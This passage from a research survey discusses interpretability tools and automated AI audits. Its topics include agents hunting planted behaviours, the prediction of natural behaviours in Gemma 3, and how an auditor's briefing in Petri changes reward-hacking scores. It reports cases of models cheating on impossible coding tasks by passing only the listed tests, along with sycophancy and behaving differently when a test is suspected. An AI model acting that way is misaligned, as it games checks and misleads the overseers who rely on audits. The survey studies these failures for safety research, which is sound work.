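When Sheshadri and colleagues offered the agent text completion without the helper, it did not use text completion at all in two thirds of runs. When the agent had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The feature dictionary showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The conversation summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

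A tool could also distract the agent. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false reports.

A stronger agent might make better use of the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that good support for the agent will matter less as agents improve. Allowing ten guesses also made the test easier. The agent had only one extra tool at a time, so these results don't show whether comparing several internal tools would help.

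### Predicting a behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether internal tools help explain behaviours that arise naturally. They judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt changed, much as Hase and Bansal's students predicted a model's rating of an altered film review.

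In one case, the language model Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short function that generates random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, its answer was 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs caused the mistake. When the investigators changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the calculation the same, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

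A software agent found thousands of such behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less.

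The table shows how well three models predicted the results of 1,294 edits for Gemma 3. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that mattered above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
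| Conversation and written descriptions of activations | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and feature dictionary | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The written descriptions come from a natural-language autoencoder, a model that turns activations into text. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered, so the predictor had to guess the connection.

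Descriptions of a model's activations can suggest a convincing but wrong explanation of its behaviour. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a well-known example and that changing the default setting would make no difference. In fact, the change eliminated the behaviour. The predictor had been right when it was given only the conversation, without the descriptions.

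### Why did the tools do better in auditing games?

Narrow training to plant a behaviour often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current conversation. In a game where a model has to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for an active concept that doesn't appear in the prompt. On this task, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 21% accuracy for its oracle, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little. Success with planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain natural ones.

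The test of natural behaviours also has limits. Predictors had to forecast the results of edits that anyone could simply try, so Karvonen and colleagues treat the task as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. They also kept only behaviours with fairly clear causes, and let the predictors read activations but not change them. Their result doesn't cover circuits or swaps of internal values, which might reveal causes better.

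Supporters of internal tools often say the tools are for suggesting ideas, not for deciding between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published cases in which written descriptions of activations had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older models without giving the cause. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an analyst should first list the obvious causes and test them.

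### Can the model explain itself?

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models about their own behaviour. In one test, a user described a dispute, said who they thought was in the wrong, and asked the model to judge. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have judged differently without the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B, a small model, said yes almost every time, and a much larger model from the same family never did, so an analyst could not use either model's answers to tell whether the opinion had changed a particular judgment.

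The small model improved greatly after training on the results of thousands of prompt edits, saying yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of those where it hadn't. But in a separate test, a different model with the same training predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had learned to observe its own workings. Earlier studies of this question had mixed results. Until the findings agree, an analyst should treat a self-explanation as a prediction to test rather than as direct evidence of how the model works.

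Written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. In models that reason in writing, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the reasoning visible.

### The auditor's briefing can change the result

Software agents also test how often a model misbehaves. In the tool Petri, one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user. A second, the target, responds, and a third scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues found in *Audit tools of the trade* that the scores can depend heavily on the material the auditor receives.

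They tested for reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. Some auditors received a real codebase for inspiration, while others received a description of a related benchmark and records of the target's behaviour on it. Each score in the table is an average over about 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark description and records |
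|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same Grok 4.5 model could therefore look almost free of reward hacking or highly prone to it. Auditors who received only the benchmark's short description produced nearly the same increase as in the last column, so most of that increase came from the description. They may have learned from the description what kind of situation would tempt the target. The codebase may have pushed auditors towards ordinary, less tempting situations, or made the target behave better because the task seemed real.

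The result doesn't apply to every audit. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, and the records made no difference when Slater and colleagues used another team's instructions for reward hacking. Language models did all the scoring, their scores agreed only moderately, and no person checked them. Still, a reader needs to know how the auditor was briefed to interpret an audit score, just as they need the background cases to interpret a SHAP score.

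### When software does the comparing

The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how agents can now choose among probes, feature dictionaries and circuit tools themselves. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) present an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature, tests them on new prompts and keeps a record that a person can check.

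The main advantage of such agents is that researchers can measure how often they are wrong. AuditBench tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models, running each combination 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations. No group of human experts could do that many. But measuring errors this way requires a known answer, and for real models researchers often rely on expert opinion instead.

Expert explanations can be an unreliable standard for judging new ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent to explain the parts of circuits that researchers had already studied in six tasks. The agent's accounts often matched the published ones. In one mismatch, the experts had described a component as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 texts, it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. A match can also mislead,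 because Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the parts of one published circuit from memory. When Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the agent's experimental results with noise, its performance fell sharply, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. But an analyst who saw only its final account couldn't tell how much it had discovered rather than remembered.

A human check adds most when the person looks at the evidence directly. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three language models write explanations for 16,384 features of another model. Three human experts then inspected some of the features, and software extended their judgments to the rest. Two features had accurate explanations. One responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and the other to "state". The fault became clear only when an expert compared the two and saw that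 the first feature skipped "state" for no sensible reason.

Kim and colleagues compared the experts' work with an automatic rule based on scores from language models. Many features responded to a jumble of unrelated text. The rule flagged only 10% of these and classified most of the rest as well explained, while the experts' sessions flagged 67% to 87%. But across all types of fault, each expert's results scored between 0.37 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect, barely better than the rule's 0.36. The labels the experts gave by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, so the weak step was the software's extension of their judgments. One of the researchers set the standard for these scores with help from a language model, so the figures measure agreement with that person's view.

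The order of reading also seemed to matter. One expert began with the points on which the three language-model agents agreed, then looked for matching examples, and later reversed three judgments. The other two formed their own view from the examples first and didn't have this problem. Three experts are too few to establish a rule, but an analyst can easily take the precaution of looking at what the model did before reading the agents' shared conclusion.

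### A proposal for shared review standards

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a system for reviewing this kind of research after publication as well as before. It has three parts:

- an online platform for failed replications, criticisms and small follow-up results that don't fit into a paper;
- guidelines that researchers develop from those discussions and keep revising;
- a record of the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims on which each conclusion depends.

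Their draft guidelines also include checks for particular methods. Researchers who swap activations between prompts should try several kinds of prompt. Those who study a dictionary feature should check whether it fails to respond when its concept is present. That check would have caught the feature that did not respond to "state".

People may treat a completed checklist as proof. Lan and colleagues recognise this risk and want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements. Agreeing on standard settings wouldn't be enough either. When Mahale fixed the most influential setting in the GPT-2 study, the statements still differed 59% of the time. Mahale suggests accepting a claim only if at least 80% of defensible settings lead to it, and the most common statement reached 41%. That rule would filter out claims that depend on one analyst's choices, but a claim could pass and still be wrong if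 all the settings shared a flaw.

The proposed record of evidence would be especially useful when software does the audit. It should include the auditor's instructions and reference material, the tools it used, and the explanations it tested and rejected. If a company published only Grok's score of 1.3 for reward hacking, the result would be real, but a regulator would need the rest of the record to find the 9.1.
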